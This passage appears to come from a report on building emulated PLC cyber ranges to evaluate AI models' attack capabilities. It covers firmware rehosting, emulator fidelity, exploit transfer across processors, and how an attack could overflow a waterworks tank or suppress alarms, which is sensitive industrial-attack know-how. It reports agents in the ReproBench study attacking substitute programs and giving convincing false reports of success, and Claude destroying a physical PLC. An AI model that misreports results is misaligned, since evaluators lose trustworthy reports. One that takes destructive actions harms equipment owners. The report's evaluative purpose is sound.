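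**Porting** changes the firmware so that it runs on a board the emulator already supports. *Firmware Re-hosting Through Static Binary-level Porting* (Xin, Wen and colleagues, 2021) presents FirmPorter, a tool that finds the hardware start-up code and the drivers (the code that operates each peripheral) in a firmware image and redirects the firmware to replacements. It leaves the rest of the manufacturer's code unchanged. In several of the team's images, sensor readings came through an emulated serial port instead of a converter chip. The team acknowledged that replacing the drivers rules out studying security flaws in them.

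Hofhammer and colleagues ran firmware for small ARM processors directly on larger ARM processors, without translating most instructions. This made testing up to eight times faster than with comparable tools. But some instructions behave differently on the two processors, so the team had to write software to imitate the original behaviour. For example, loading certain special values into the register that holds the next instruction's address ends interrupt handling on the small processors, but makes an ordinary program on the larger ones jump to the loaded address.

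Protocol imitation, the method behind IEC Server, uses none of the device's firmware, so an AI model attacking it is attacking code written by the imitation's builders. The method is often the cheapest way to populate a large range, and an operator display connected to the imitation may still work normally.

### How often rehosting works

Published success rates run from about 16% to 100%, largely because the researchers tested different firmware and had different ideas of success.

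An early large study, *Automated Dynamic Firmware Analysis at Scale* (2015), selected 1,580 Linux firmware images that contained a web interface and started the web server in 246 of them. Firmadyne and then FirmAE automated more of the process. According to Hong and colleagues, FirmAE applies five kinds of repair that its developers derived from failures in 437 images.

Shen and colleagues compared FirmAE on two collections with their own system, FirmPilot, which uses language models to read the error messages and propose repairs. Both systems had to produce a web service that a fixed test program could reach. Hong and colleagues also let language models make repairs, but tested only 21 images and required that network services respond to requests.

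| System | Images | What counted as working | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automated Dynamic Firmware Analysis at Scale* | 1,580 | Web server started | 15.6% |
| FirmAE, tested by Shen and colleagues | 1,122 | Web service reachable | 79.4% |
| FirmAE, tested by Shen and colleagues | 10,033 | Web service reachable | 25.5% |
| FirmPilot | 1,122 | Web service reachable | 82.2% |
| FirmPilot | 10,033 | Web service reachable | 52.4% |
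| FirmCure | 21 | Service answers requests | 90.5% |
| FirmPorter | 11 | A separate standard for each image | 100% |

FirmAE's success rate fell from 79.4% on its own public benchmark to 25.5% on a larger collection, probably because its repairs suited the benchmark images unusually well. A range builder who reads only the higher figure may overestimate how many devices will work.

The definition of success matters almost as much. On the large collection, FirmAE got 39.3% of images to respond on the network, but only 25.5% to offer a reachable web service. All 21 of FirmCure's images opened a network port, but two of them did not answer requests properly. FirmPilot stops making repairs as soon as the web service responds, so its success rate doesn't show whether the rest of the device works. Pandawan, another system, measures how far the firmware gets through its start-up, according to *Relocate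 and Emulate* (2026). That would reveal more missing parts than checking for a web response does, though a device can finish starting and still behave wrongly.

Xin and colleagues set a different standard for each image. The most complicated image came from a Schneider remote terminal unit, a field controller used at distant sites, and contained 19,221 functions. The unit supports hundreds of protocol conversions, too many for the team to test. They counted the emulation as successful if it ran correctly from power-up to the start of its main application, and they also logged in and visited its web pages. This standard was reasonable for the flaw they wanted to study, but someone testing an attack on a protocol conversion could not rely on it.

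These figures are weak evidence of how often rehosting would work for PLCs, because the large collections contain Linux firmware, while many industrial controllers run specialised real-time operating systems. FirmPorter handled such systems, but only two of its eleven images came from industrial controllers. If builders fill a range with whatever firmware they can rehost, they leave out the devices that depend most on unusual hardware, and a model's score on the range will not show how well it would do against those devices.

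### A PLC imitated on a Gumstix board

Jaromin (2013), in *Emulation of Industrial Control Field Device Protocols*, compared an imitation PLC with the original in unusual detail. He wanted a decoy that would attract attackers on the internet and record what they did. He wrote programs to imitate a Koyo DirectLogic 405 PLC with firmware version 4.0.1735, and ran them on a Gumstix, a tiny Linux computer, and on an ordinary PC.

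The emulated device had a web page, a Modbus service and a service for HAP, the manufacturer's own protocol. It answered many HAP requests from a file of recorded requests and replies. A small script changed some of the values so that the switches and timers seemed to be controlling something, but no control program was running.

Jaromin sent the same requests to the PLC and the imitation, and compared what came back:

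| Test | Result on the Gumstix |
|---|---|
| Network fingerprint scan with Nmap | 106 of 109 fields matched (97.25%) |
| Requests for the home page | 99.79% of the compared bytes matched |
| HAP queries | 100% of the compared bytes matched |
| Known password attack with Metasploit | 5 of 5 attempts succeeded at each speed |

Nmap identifies devices by their network responses, and Metasploit is a collection of ready-made attacks for testing security. The scores are high, and they are roughly the right measure for a decoy, since Jaromin wanted to fool people probing the device with common tools.

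The tests cover much less of the PLC than the number of requests suggests. For the web and HAP tests, Jaromin sent up to 1,000 requests at each speed, but every web request was for the same page and every HAP query was for the same device description. The repetitions show that the imitation handled these requests consistently, but provide no evidence about others. The manufacturer's programming software can send hundreds of different commands, and the imitation supported only a few of them.

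The byte scores also leave out failed requests. At the fastest rate the real PLC could handle, the Gumstix completed only 319 of 1,000 page requests and 636 of 1,000 HAP queries, and Jaromin compared bytes only for those. An attacker who sent requests at that rate would have noticed a large difference between the devices, even though the score was still 99.79%.

The perfect attack score shows that Jaromin successfully copied a known flaw, but not whether the two devices share any flaw he didn't copy. He knew that this firmware version had a weakness in its password protection and deliberately built the same weakness into the emulated device, so the Metasploit attack worked on both.

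Jaromin knew that the real PLC's web server had a buffer overflow, a flaw in which too much input overwrites neighbouring memory. He did not have enough information to reproduce it, and he thought his emulated PLC very unlikely to have it, since he had written the software differently for different hardware. Flaws of this kind would not have changed the scores, however many the real PLC had.

An emulated device can also have weaknesses that the real one lacks. The imitation PLC's web server was a Python program on Linux, so an AI model that found a flaw in that program could take over the imitation by a route that does not exist on the Koyo device.

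### Network responses, code execution, timing and faults

Jaromin's scores mostly measure network responses, meaning whether the emulated device sends the same reply as the real one to the same message. Matching these responses may be enough for an attack that misuses legitimate commands, such as an unauthorized instruction to stop a motor. Even then, the emulated device must enforce the same permissions as the real controller, including in states that its builders never recorded.

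To reproduce an attack that corrupts memory, an emulator has to execute the same instructions as the device, with the same relevant contents in memory. Xin and colleagues checked this for five of their images by recording the instructions that ran during an attack on the emulator and on a physical development board. The execution paths matched completely, as did the contents of the affected memory after the attack.

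This is strong evidence, but the test conditions were easy. The team chose development boards because such recordings are difficult to get from a device like a PLC. They also switched off interrupts during the comparison so that the two recordings would line up. A working PLC relies on interrupts, and an exploit that succeeds without them may fail when one arrives at the wrong moment. Some memory addresses also differed because a replacement driver needed a different amount of space. The team argued that a good exploit should depend on fixed addresses as little as possible, but an AI model that has seen only the emulator might well write one that depends on them.

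**Timing** can differ even when every reply is correct. For ordinary web and HAP requests, the Gumstix took on average between 1.3 and 98.6 times as long as the PLC, depending on the type and rate of request. The PC was much faster than the PLC. If a P20 must finish its scan cycle within 20 milliseconds and an exploit adds 30, the watchdog timer will put the physical controller into a fault state. An emulator without a watchdog would let the exploit finish and record a success. Tychalas and colleagues found that CODESYS inserts instructions with no useful effect into control programs, and noted that embedded systems typically use such instructions as deliberate delays. The length of those delays may be very different on a fast server.

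When a fault damages a program, the program might stop, restart the controller or continue with bad values. The same memory error can crash one device and go unnoticed on another. The real Koyo PLC had a flaw that let an attacker exhaust its resources and make its web page unavailable for several minutes. Jaromin's emulated PLC could imitate the outage by not responding for a few minutes while its other programs kept running. Someone watching from the network would see the same failure, but the imitation doesn't show whether the real controller would also stop running its pump.

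### Replaying the same inputs on both

The direct way to check an emulator is to repeat the same inputs on the physical device. Testers load the same firmware version and settings onto both, put them in the same starting state, and send the same messages in the same order at the same speed. They record the replies, the delays, any faults and, for a PLC, how its outputs behaved. Then they reset both and repeat the test, because one odd result may be chance.

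A second physical device is worth including if possible. If two real P20s respond differently to 2% of the inputs, a 2% difference between the emulator and one of them is no reason for concern.

The inputs largely determine what the check can reveal. Ordinary requests show whether the emulator works in normal use. Inputs that caused a fault in the emulator show whether the real device has the same flaw. To find flaws in the device that the emulator lacks, testers need inputs from other sources, such as published reports of such flaws or fuzzing of the physical hardware (automatically sending it many varied inputs and watching for failures).

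Suppose testers do all this for the P20 and group inputs that trigger the same flaw:

| | Appears on the physical P20 | Does not appear on the physical P20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Appears in the emulator** | 18 flaws | 6 flaws |
| **Does not appear in the emulator** | 12 flaws | |

The testers should report two error rates. Of the 24 flaws found in the emulator, 6 (25%) are false. Of the 30 flaws on the physical device, the emulator misses 12 (40%). Reporting only that "75% of the emulator's flaws were confirmed" would hide the missed flaws, as would replaying only the emulator's own crashes on the device. Both rates apply only to flaws that the chosen inputs triggered, and the P20 may have others.

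In a range that tests AI models, flaws that exist only in the emulator push the score up by giving the model extra ways to succeed, while real flaws that the emulator lacks push it down by removing attacks that would have worked on the device. The two errors may roughly cancel out, but confirming this requires measuring both.

Evaluators can also replay the model's own exploits on the real device. If four of the six exploits that succeeded in the P20 range also work on a physical P20, that is good evidence that at least some of the model's results transfer directly. It does not show that the model would have succeeded in exactly 4 of 10 runs against the physical device, because the model could have corrected an exploit that failed there or found one of the 12 flaws that the emulator lacks. To measure its success rate on the physical device, evaluators would have to let it attack that device.

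### Flaws confirmed on devices

Several teams have carried findings between emulators and hardware, with encouraging results, though the numbers are small.

Xin and colleagues replayed an exploit or a demonstration of a flaw on the physical device for each of their eleven firmware images, and all eleven worked. The most relevant case for industrial ranges is the Schneider Modicon M241, a PLC that uses CODESYS. The team developed an attack program in the emulator, based on earlier work by Airbus researchers, and loaded it onto a real M241. The real PLC then sent a waiting computer the same message that the emulated one had sent. The emulator still depended partly on the hardware, since the team had taken a device apart to identify its processor.

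The eleven successes are evidence that this method rarely produces flaws that exist only in the emulator. However, the team had planted several of the flaws itself, in code that the porting process did not change. The team also switched off a protection that normally prevents a processor from executing data as code. Every test started with a flaw present in the emulator, so the result does not measure how many of the devices' flaws the emulator would miss.

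Hong and colleagues started with ten publicly known vulnerabilities and reproduced all of them in their emulator, which is some evidence about how often it misses flaws. But known flaws in Linux devices are often in web interfaces and other network services, which developers of rehosting tools put the most effort into restoring. A tool could therefore reproduce all ten and still miss many flaws in drivers or kernels. The team also found five previously unknown vulnerabilities in commercial devices.

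Shen and colleagues ran an attack-testing tool called RouterSploit against their rehosted firmware and checked 193 of the tool's findings by hand. Checking by hand helps remove the tool's mistakes, but a finding that passes can still be false for the real device if it depends on a setting that FirmPilot supplied.

### When a rough emulator is good enough

Researchers looking for flaws often accept a rough emulator on purpose. Cisco's security research group, Talos, used one for the Socomec DIRIS M-70, a gateway that passes data between energy equipment and other networks. A protection on the chip prevented its researcher from watching the software run on the device. But the manufacturer's update file was not encrypted, and the researcher could copy the working memory while the chip was halted.

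The researcher emulated only the thread that handles Modbus messages, because emulating the entire gateway would have taken a long time. He started the thread at the point where a message had already arrived. It accepts more than 700 types of message, so he used a fuzzer to explore them. The work led to six recorded vulnerabilities that could make the gateway stop working, and Socomec has patched all of them.

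The researcher admitted that a single thread would not match how the gateway operates. The approach worked because code that interprets messages depends very little on the surrounding hardware. The manufacturer's decision to patch is good evidence that the flaws were real. Other crashes in the emulator might not have reflected real flaws, for instance if code that the researcher skipped would have rejected the message earlier. Cisco Talos gives no count of such cases and didn't need one for its purpose, since a false alarm takes some of a researcher's time and a confirmed flaw is useful however crude the emulator was.

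An emulator's false alarms and missing parts matter more to someone measuring an AI model than to someone hunting for flaws. A flaw hunter discards the false alarms, but in a range every false alarm that the model exploits counts toward its score. An emulator with one working thread also can't test whether the model would notice that another part of the gateway had restarted, or whether it could keep control for longer than a few seconds.

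How closely an emulator must match the real device depends on the claim it is used to support. Showing that a particular exploit works on a physical P20 requires trying it on one, even if the emulator is very good. But an emulator running the manufacturer's own code can provide useful evidence of the model's general ability even when some exploits fail on the device, because finding a real mistake in that code is a relevant skill.

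That argument doesn't extend to flaws in the builders' own additions. A model that took over Jaromin's imitation through its Python web server would have shown that it can attack a small Linux computer, which evaluators could have tested more cheaply without any PLC. Evaluators should therefore check whether the exploited flaw was in the manufacturer's code or in the builders' replacement for it before counting a success as evidence about controllers.

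## Judging transfer to another processor family or firmware version

Suppose the emulated P20 passes these checks, and the AI model's exploit also works on a physical P20 with firmware 3.1. A utility may also own P20s with another firmware version, and a controller from a different company with a different processor. Whether the range result applies to those devices depends on whether they share the features of the tested P20 that the attack relied on.

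### What can differ between two devices

The instruction set, the machine language that a processor executes, defines the processor family. Devices can also differ in byte order, which is whether they store the smallest or the largest part of a number first. If one device stores the number 1 in four bytes, a device with the opposite order reads them as 16,777,216. Many exploits have to supply an exact memory address, and an address in the wrong byte order would send the processor to the wrong place.

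A memory management unit (MMU) is a circuit that stops a program from accessing memory it isn't allowed to use. Many cheap devices lack one. The C library is a collection of basic functions that the programs on a device share, including those that allocate and free memory. The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, decides where each variable is stored and may add checks that block some attacks.

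The last column of this table uses the four claims from the P20 example: the exploit works, other devices have the same flaw, the model can break into an unfamiliar controller, and a real tank would overflow.

| What differs | Possible effect | Claims at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | Exploit code for one processor does not run on another | Exploit, ability |
| Byte order | Addresses inside the exploit come out wrong | Exploit |
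| Memory protection | An error that stops one device silently damages another | Exploit, ability |
| Operating system | Programs use different memory locations and recover differently from crashes | Exploit, ability |
| C library | A memory error shows up at once, later or never | Exploit, ability |
| Compiler | Variables move, and added checks may block the attack | Exploit |
| Manufacturer's code | The flawed code may be absent, and outputs may behave differently after a fault | All four |
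| Version and settings | An update may have fixed the flaw, or the vulnerable service may be off | Exploit, flaw |

Any of these differences can break an exploit. The flaw itself is more likely to survive a change of processor, because the programmer's mistake is in the source code, and manufacturers often compile the same source for several processors. Exceptions include overflows caused by a sum that is too large for 32 bits but fits into 64.

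The model may perform worse on the new device because its training data included much less code for that processor, or because the device returns less information about why an attempt failed. The overflow depends mostly on the plant, but the manufacturer's code can also affect it, because one controller might switch its pump off after a fault while another leaves it running.

### Passwords, protocols and shared code

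If the model took over the P20 by trying the default password in the manual, the same attack would work on every controller with that password, whatever its instruction set or C library.

Attacks on protocols that accept commands without a login transfer in a similar way. López-Morales and colleagues say many PLC protocols lack strong security features because their designers didn't plan for them. An attack that sends a legitimate stop command should therefore work on any controller that uses the same protocol and adds no protection of its own. It will fail on a controller that uses a different protocol, even one with an identical processor. For these attacks, an evaluator should check which protocols and passwords the other devices use before looking at their processors.

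A flaw in shared software may exist in products from many companies, but the exploit may still need changes for each one. Bytes, Rajput and colleagues (2023) tested this in *FieldFuzz* with CODESYS, control software used in many makes of PLC. They cited an estimate that it runs on at least a fifth of the PLCs in use worldwide.

The team found that a message sent out of turn could crash a standard CODESYS component. They replayed it on several devices, including a WAGO PLC, two small ARM computers and virtual machines on an Intel server. The crash behaved the same on Intel and ARM processors but differed between 32-bit and 64-bit systems. No value of the original length crashed the 64-bit version, but a longer one did. On a 32-bit Intel system, the original message usually caused no crash once the team switched on address randomisation, which changes where a program sits in memory each time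 it starts.

This is good evidence that a flaw in shared code can affect controllers from different processor families and manufacturers. It is weaker evidence that exploits carry over, because crashing a controller is usually easier than taking control of it. A controller that runs CODESYS also may not have the flaw, since builds differ. The seven that the team compared ranged from 4.6 to 103.9 megabytes, partly because they included different components.

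In a second experiment, Bytes and colleagues planted memory errors in 20 small control programs and tested each with varied inputs for an hour. All 20 crashed at least once on a 64-bit Intel system, but seven never crashed on a BeagleBone, a small computer with a 32-bit ARM processor. The BeagleBone handled only about half as many inputs per second, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because it still processed roughly a million in an hour. The Intel system needed at most about 156,000 inputs to crash each of those seven programs for the first time.

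ICSFuzz, the earlier tool from Tychalas and colleagues, crashed all 20 programs on a WAGO PLC that also has an ARM processor, so ARM processors do not always hide these errors. Bytes and colleagues attribute such differences to the parts of CODESYS that manage memory and handle errors, which vary between devices. In their 32-bit version, one of those parts sometimes blocked a harmful operation before it caused a crash. They ran each test only once, and the two tools delivered inputs differently, so the individual crash counts may not be repeatable.

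### The same flaws on four ARM systems

In *What You Corrupt Is Not What You Crash* (2018), Muench, Stijohann and colleagues examined how much behaviour can vary within one processor family. They planted the same flaws in software for four ARM-based systems and recorded what each did when an input triggered them.

The team used two open-source libraries that are common in small devices. One, mbed TLS, encrypts network connections, and the other, expat, reads structured text files. The team planted five kinds of flaw in each:

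- A stack overflow writes too much data into the memory where a function keeps its temporary variables.
- A heap overflow does the same in the area from which programs borrow memory as they run.
- A double free returns the same borrowed memory twice.
- A null pointer dereference uses address zero as if it held valid data.
- A format string flaw treats an attacker's text as instructions for printing.

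Each flaw had its own trigger, so the team could test them separately. They recompiled the software for each system, which gave ten cases per system:

| System | Operating system | MMU | Immediate crash or reboot | Late crash or hang | Wrong output | No visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small computer set up as a desktop | Full Linux | Yes | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linksys router | Embedded Linux | Yes | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
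| Foscam camera | uClinux | No | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Microcontroller board | None | No | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The four systems had processors from the same family, but the share of immediate crashes fell from 100% to zero across them. Processor family alone was therefore not enough to predict whether results would transfer between them.

The desktop system and the router behaved differently largely because of their C libraries. The desktop's library checks its records of allocated memory and stopped the program soon after a heap overflow. With the router's smaller library, the program kept running and crashed later, often while shutting down.

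The format string flaw made programs on both full and embedded Linux try to access forbidden memory, and the memory management unit (MMU) stopped them. The camera and the microcontroller had no MMU to block the same access. When the planted flaw caused a write to address zero, the camera froze for a few seconds and restarted, because its operating system, uClinux, keeps part of its kernel there. A watchdog timer may have caused the restart. The microcontroller wrote the data and kept running, since its firmware did not depend on that location.

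The study measured visible faults and did not test whether an attacker could exploit the flaws. A flaw that causes no visible fault may be just as exploitable as one that does, or more so, because a device that doesn't detect damaged memory may not stop an attacker from using it. So the drop from ten to zero doesn't mean that the microcontroller was safer.

The study is relevant to AI agents because they often try an input, watch for a crash and use it to decide what to do next. On the camera, six of the ten triggered flaws would have given an agent no crash. A model that depends heavily on crashes could do well on an emulated Linux router and badly on a bare microcontroller, even if both contain the same flaw.

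An emulator can also give an agent more feedback than the physical device would. Muench and colleagues ran a microcontroller's software in an emulator and added six kinds of check for damaged memory, which together caught every planted error that the inputs triggered. On the physical board, a simple test of whether the device still responded correctly caught only two of the five kinds of error. Evaluators should therefore expect an agent to score higher with the emulator and these checks than with the board alone. A real attacker who had the firmware might be able to build a similar emulator, so this help isn't necessarily unrealistic, but evaluators should report it with the score.

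These findings apply to memory errors. Muench and colleagues note that many known flaws in embedded devices are simpler, such as weak authentication and insecure management pages. An agent that logs in with a default password gets the same clear sign of success on a microcontroller as on a desktop.

### Carrying an exploit between two WAGO controllers

In 2026, the security company Forescout tested whether AI could help adapt an exploit from one PLC to a similar model. Its researchers had previously written an exploit for the WAGO 750-852 that used a flaw in Nucleus, network software found in several products. They now wanted to use the same flaw to run their own code on a WAGO 750-831.

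The AI started with the working exploit, the firmware of the second PLC and a physical 750-831 to test against. The original security notice had already listed that firmware as vulnerable, so the AI did not have to find out whether the flaw was there. But it had no source code, and no debugger to show what was happening inside the PLC.

The researchers first used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which located the known flaw in the new firmware and crashed the PLC after some false starts. Gaining control of the PLC took much longer. Claude pursued false leads, and several sessions reached their text limit before it found out why its attempts failed. The researchers then switched to Claude Opus 4.6, which could process more text at once. They told it where in the firmware the flaw took effect and helped it translate selected parts of the firmware into readable code.

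The obstacle was a difference in how the second PLC processed the incoming data. After Claude worked out this difference, it went from a first harmless test to two working demonstrations in 12 minutes, each making the PLC send a network message. The final stage of development took 8 hours and 32 minutes of session time over several days and cost $535.74 in model usage. That figure excludes the earlier stages and the researchers' time.

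Forescout then asked Claude to extend the demonstrations into a tool for controlling the PLC remotely. One attempt wrote to the PLC's permanent storage and destroyed the device.

The two PLCs came from the same manufacturer and shared the flawed component, which is close to the best case for transfer. The second PLC had the same flaw, but the exploit didn't work on it until Claude and the researchers adapted it. The test shows what Claude could do with an expert correcting it, but gives little evidence that it could have done the same alone. Forescout accepts that the same researcher could have adapted the exploit without AI in less time and at lower cost.

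This is one exploit on one new target, reported by Forescout, which sells protection for this kind of equipment. But Forescout openly reported the human help and the destroyed PLC, which makes its account more credible. AI companies have released considerably stronger models since Opus 4.6, so less help is probably needed now.

Unlike the destroyed PLC, an emulated P20 can be reset in seconds after a harmful mistake. An agent that needs twenty destructive attempts before it succeeds would get a full score on such a range, but it would need twenty spare controllers to do the same on hardware. Evaluators should therefore count the attempts that would have permanently damaged the real device, if the emulator is accurate enough to reveal them.

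### A classifier trained on one PLC

In *Oops, It Halted Again*, Jo and Ahmed (2025) trained a support vector machine on one PLC and tried it on others with different instruction sets. Support vector machines are a much older and simpler kind of machine learning than language models. This one learned to sort small pieces of a PLC's memory into program code, metadata that organises the memory, empty padding and everything else. They wanted to find where in memory a change would do the most damage.

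Jo and Ahmed trained their classifier on data from a Schneider M221, which has a Renesas processor. The data included about 60 control programs, roughly 180 samples of metadata and more than 60 compressed project files. They chose features that did not require knowledge of the instruction set, such as how random the bytes looked and how often similar patterns repeated nearby. They then applied the classifier to a Schneider M241 and an Allen-Bradley PLC, which both have ARM processors.

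Jo and Ahmed attacked only the two Schneider PLCs, one with a Renesas processor and the other with an ARM processor. Both accepted memory commands through the same Schneider protocol, whereas the Allen-Bradley protocol did not allow memory access in that way. The protocol therefore determined which PLCs the researchers could attack.

The outcomes still differed between the M221 and the M241. Changes to the M221's metadata made it halt, and changes to its control program made it behave in unintended ways. The M241 rejected many more of the requests, although some of the rejected writes also made it halt. Changes to one 2.9-megabyte region made the M241 malfunction without halting.

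Jo and Ahmed conclude that their classifier generalised across architectures, but their figures support this only weakly. The classifier labelled 86.7% of the M221's control program as code, but only 0.85% of the M241 region that held ARM program code. The comparison is imperfect because the M241 region contained firmware and the classifier had learned from control programs. Still, a classifier that recognised code on any processor should have labelled much more of that region as code.

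The classifier also labelled the 2.9-megabyte region where changes made the M241 misbehave as padding. An attacker who trusted the classifier might have ignored that region. The researchers found it because they also tested memory that the classifier had not singled out. The attacks on the M241 are therefore evidence of gaps in its memory protection, but they provide little evidence about whether the classifier had learned something that transfers.

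When a language model succeeds on a second device, the success may come from the model's general ability or from a weakness that almost any method would have found. Running a simple automated tool against the same device would help to distinguish these explanations. If the tool succeeds as often as the model, the result is mainly evidence about the device.

### Language models across processor families

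No published benchmark appears to test whether language models can exploit the same flaw in a program compiled for ARM, MIPS, PowerPC and x86 processors, with everything else unchanged. The closest benchmarks each test part of this.

*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 30 known flaws in routers, cameras and similar devices. Given a flaw's public identification number, an agent had to find the right firmware, get the vulnerable program running and trigger the flaw. Each model made three attempts per flaw, for 450 runs on a computer with a 64-bit ARM processor.

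Only 16 of the 450 runs triggered the target flaw in the real software. Six of these were among the 15 attempts at a flaw in a Xiaomi router, which uses the same instruction set as the test computer, so its program could run without an emulator. Attempts at the other 29 flaws succeeded 10 times out of 435. The gap is large, but it rests on a single router, whose flaw may have been easier to trigger for other reasons.

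He et al. conclude that the agent could succeed only on devices with the same architecture as the test computer. That seems too strong, because its other ten successes ran in an emulator. Six of those ten used a version of MikroTik's router software made for virtual machines, which is much easier to start than firmware tied to a physical device. In another 93 runs, the agent found the right program but couldn't get it running. Most of these failures involved MIPS devices.

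The processor family mattered here mainly because it differed from the test computer's. An agent attacking a physical MIPS router over a network would not need to emulate the router, though it might want a copy to test its exploit on. The benchmark therefore shows that a different processor family makes preparation harder, but not whether it makes the attack itself harder.

In 204 of the 450 runs, the agents avoided the difficulty by writing a substitute program with a similar flaw and attacking that, sometimes with a convincing report of success. He and colleagues gave no credit for triggering a flaw in a substitute. An evaluator who accepted the agents' reports would have concluded that the models could handle many more kinds of device than they could.

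The benchmark also suggests that flaws that don't depend on the processor aren't necessarily easier for a model. The average score, counting each model's best attempt at each flaw, was 58.5 out of 100 for buffer overflows, 48.9 for command injection (tricking a device into running an attacker's commands) and 46.0 for bypassing a login. An agent could search the firmware for functions that often cause overflows, but it couldn't search for a login check that was missing. Command injection was also so easy to imitate in a short program that many agents never obtained the firmware. The scores include credit for finding and unpacking firmware, so they are not attack success rates.

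Two other benchmarks test how well language models write code for different processors, and their results conflict. *CodegenBench* (2026) measures how efficiently the code runs. Models scored substantially lower on standard mathematical routines for Kunpeng, an ARM processor, than for x86. The paper attributes this to the models having seen too few real examples of code for that chip.

In *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* (2025), by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worst on x86 when asked to produce assembly code, the human-readable form of machine instructions. The compilation success rate was 27.85% on an x86 server and higher on ARM and RISC-V, two processor families with simple instructions. The researchers think that such instructions are easier for a language model to understand and generate.

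Both findings could be right, because making code fast requires detailed knowledge of a chip, while translating it correctly may depend more on how complicated the instructions are. The models also came from different generations. There is therefore no fixed amount to subtract from an ARM range score to estimate a score on MIPS or PowerPC. Whether the score would be higher or lower may depend on the task, and neither benchmark tested security.

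*uGen* (2026) tests attack code on different processors. The attacks extract secrets from tiny differences in a processor's timing, and they depend on the chip's internal design, which can differ between chips that share an instruction set. The language models made recurring mistakes in their reasoning and in where they placed instructions. This is evidence that attacks tied closely to hardware are hard to adapt, but most attacks on a PLC's password or network software don't depend on the chip's internal design.

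### Another version of the same firmware

A firmware update usually keeps the processor, the operating system and most of the code. It can still affect whether results transfer more than a new processor would, because manufacturers use updates to fix flaws.

Suppose the P20's manufacturer releases firmware 3.2. If the update fixes the flaw, neither the exploit nor the flaw carries over to updated devices. The model still has the same general ability and might find another way in. If the update leaves the flaw alone but adds a feature elsewhere, the flawed code may end up at a different address. The exploit might then crash the P20 without taking control, until someone adjusts it. Jo and Ahmed warn that memory regions can shift between firmware versions, and that a small misalignment can turn a takeover into a crash. They also note that the control program's location in memory can change each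 time an engineer loads a new one, so even two P20s with the same firmware may differ.

A tester can often tell which case applies without running an attack, by comparing the flawed function in the two firmware files. If the function is unchanged and messages from the network can still reach it, the flaw is probably still there. If the flaw remains but the old exploit fails on the new version, the tester can let the model attack that version with the same budget as before to see whether it can repair the exploit.

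A matching version number alone is weak evidence that a flaw carries over to another device. Some manufacturers fix a flaw in a shared component without changing its version number, so a device can look vulnerable when it isn't. In Forescout's test, the second PLC reported the same version of the network software as the first, but Claude and the researchers still had to confirm the flaw in the firmware itself.

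Evaluators also need to make sure that an agent worked on the version they meant to test. In 75 of the *ReproBench* runs, agents failed to get the correct firmware, in some cases because they downloaded the wrong version. If an evaluator lets an agent find its own firmware, the results should include a cryptographic fingerprint of the file it used, so that others can check whether it is identical to the intended file.

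### Testing the processor separately

The experiment by Muench and colleagues could be a model for the missing benchmark. They kept the processor family constant and changed the rest of the system. An evaluator could instead vary only the processor family, by planting new flaws in an open-source network service and compiling it for ARM, MIPS, PowerPC and x86 with the same operating system, C library and compiler settings. The agent would get the same instructions and budget each time, and would start in a fresh session so that it could not reuse what it had learned. A second set of runs could keep the processor constant and replace the operating system or the C library.

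The flaws should be new because a model may have memorized a published exploit for one processor family and no similar exploit for another. The evaluator should also check the emulator for each family, since emulator errors that affect only MIPS could look like a weakness in the model.

The score should include partial progress as well as complete success. *ExploitBench* (2026) divides exploitation into 16 measurable results, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker chooses. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. The eight publicly available models in the test routinely reached the flawed code and caused a crash. Of these, only GPT-5.5 took control of the program, and only for one flaw. The scoring method would carry over to PLCs, but these rates don't, because V8 has strong defences that many small devices lack.

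Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at the same flaw on each of two processors:

| Stage | ARM | MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the flaw | 18 | 17 |
| Causes a crash | 16 | 15 |
| Takes control | 10 | 3 |

The first two rows suggest that the model finds the flaw almost as well on either processor but has trouble turning the crash into control. If the evaluator reported only the last row, readers might conclude that the model understands MIPS software poorly. The evaluator could give the model a MIPS reference manual or a debugger and repeat the test. If its score rose to nine, the original gap would have been mostly due to missing information that a real attacker could easily supply.

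A test like this would not show whether a particular product has a particular flaw. Muench and colleagues warn that recompiling code for a different device can remove flaws or introduce new ones.

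## Judging whether control of a device would affect the plant

Even if the AI model's exploit works on a physical P20 and lets the model run the pump at any time, whether the tank overflows depends on the rest of the waterworks.

The tank has a floor area of 100 square metres, the pump delivers 200 cubic metres an hour, and the town draws 120. The water level therefore rises at

(inflow − outflow) / area = (200 − 120) / 100 = 0.8 metres per hour.

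If the level is 3 metres when the model takes over and the tank overflows at 5, the model has to run the pump for two and a half hours to cause an overflow. At night, when the town draws only 40 cubic metres an hour, it needs an hour and a quarter. On a hot afternoon, when the town draws more than 200, the level falls and running the pump cannot cause an overflow. The result of the same exploit depends on the town's demand because the model controls only the inflow.

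### What stands between a command and damage

An interlock is a rule or device that blocks an action under dangerous conditions. How much it helps depends on where it is. If the rule "stop the pump at 4 metres" exists only in the P20's control program, it offers little protection against someone who controls the P20. A hard-wired float switch avoids this weakness because it doesn't rely on that program.

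Plants with more dangerous processes often have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and controllers, that shuts down, or "trips", the process when a measurement passes a limit. Safety systems and interlocks protect against the consequences their designers anticipated. The float switch prevents an overflow, but it does nothing if the model turns the pump off. With the pump off and the town drawing 120 cubic metres an hour, the 300 cubic metres in the tank would run out in two and a half hours.

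Many motors also have a switch beside them that makes them ignore remote commands, like the local setting that blocked a motor start in Booz Allen's laboratory. Operators may also intervene. An alarm at 4.2 metres would sound an hour and a half into the daytime attack and leave them an hour to close a valve. At night they would have half an hour, and the nearest person might be at home asleep. The alarm also has to take its level reading from a source other than the P20, or the model may be able to suppress it.

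Finally, the attacker has to know what the signals mean. A PLC stores each reading as a number at a numbered address, and a value of 2,048 could be a water level, a temperature or the speed of a fan.

Software ranges tend to treat these obstacles as follows, although ranges with real equipment do better on some of them:

| Obstacle | In the waterworks | Typical software range |
|---|---|---|
| Process physics | The tank takes hours to fill | A few equations, sometimes speeded up |
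| Interlock | A float switch cuts the pump's power | Missing, or inside the PLC's own program |
| Separate safety system | An independent controller trips the process | Missing |
| Local setting | The pump ignores remote commands | Missing |
| Operators | Someone sees the alarm and closes a valve | Missing |
| Meaning of signals | The attacker must work out which number is the level | Clear labels give it away |

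For the waterworks,

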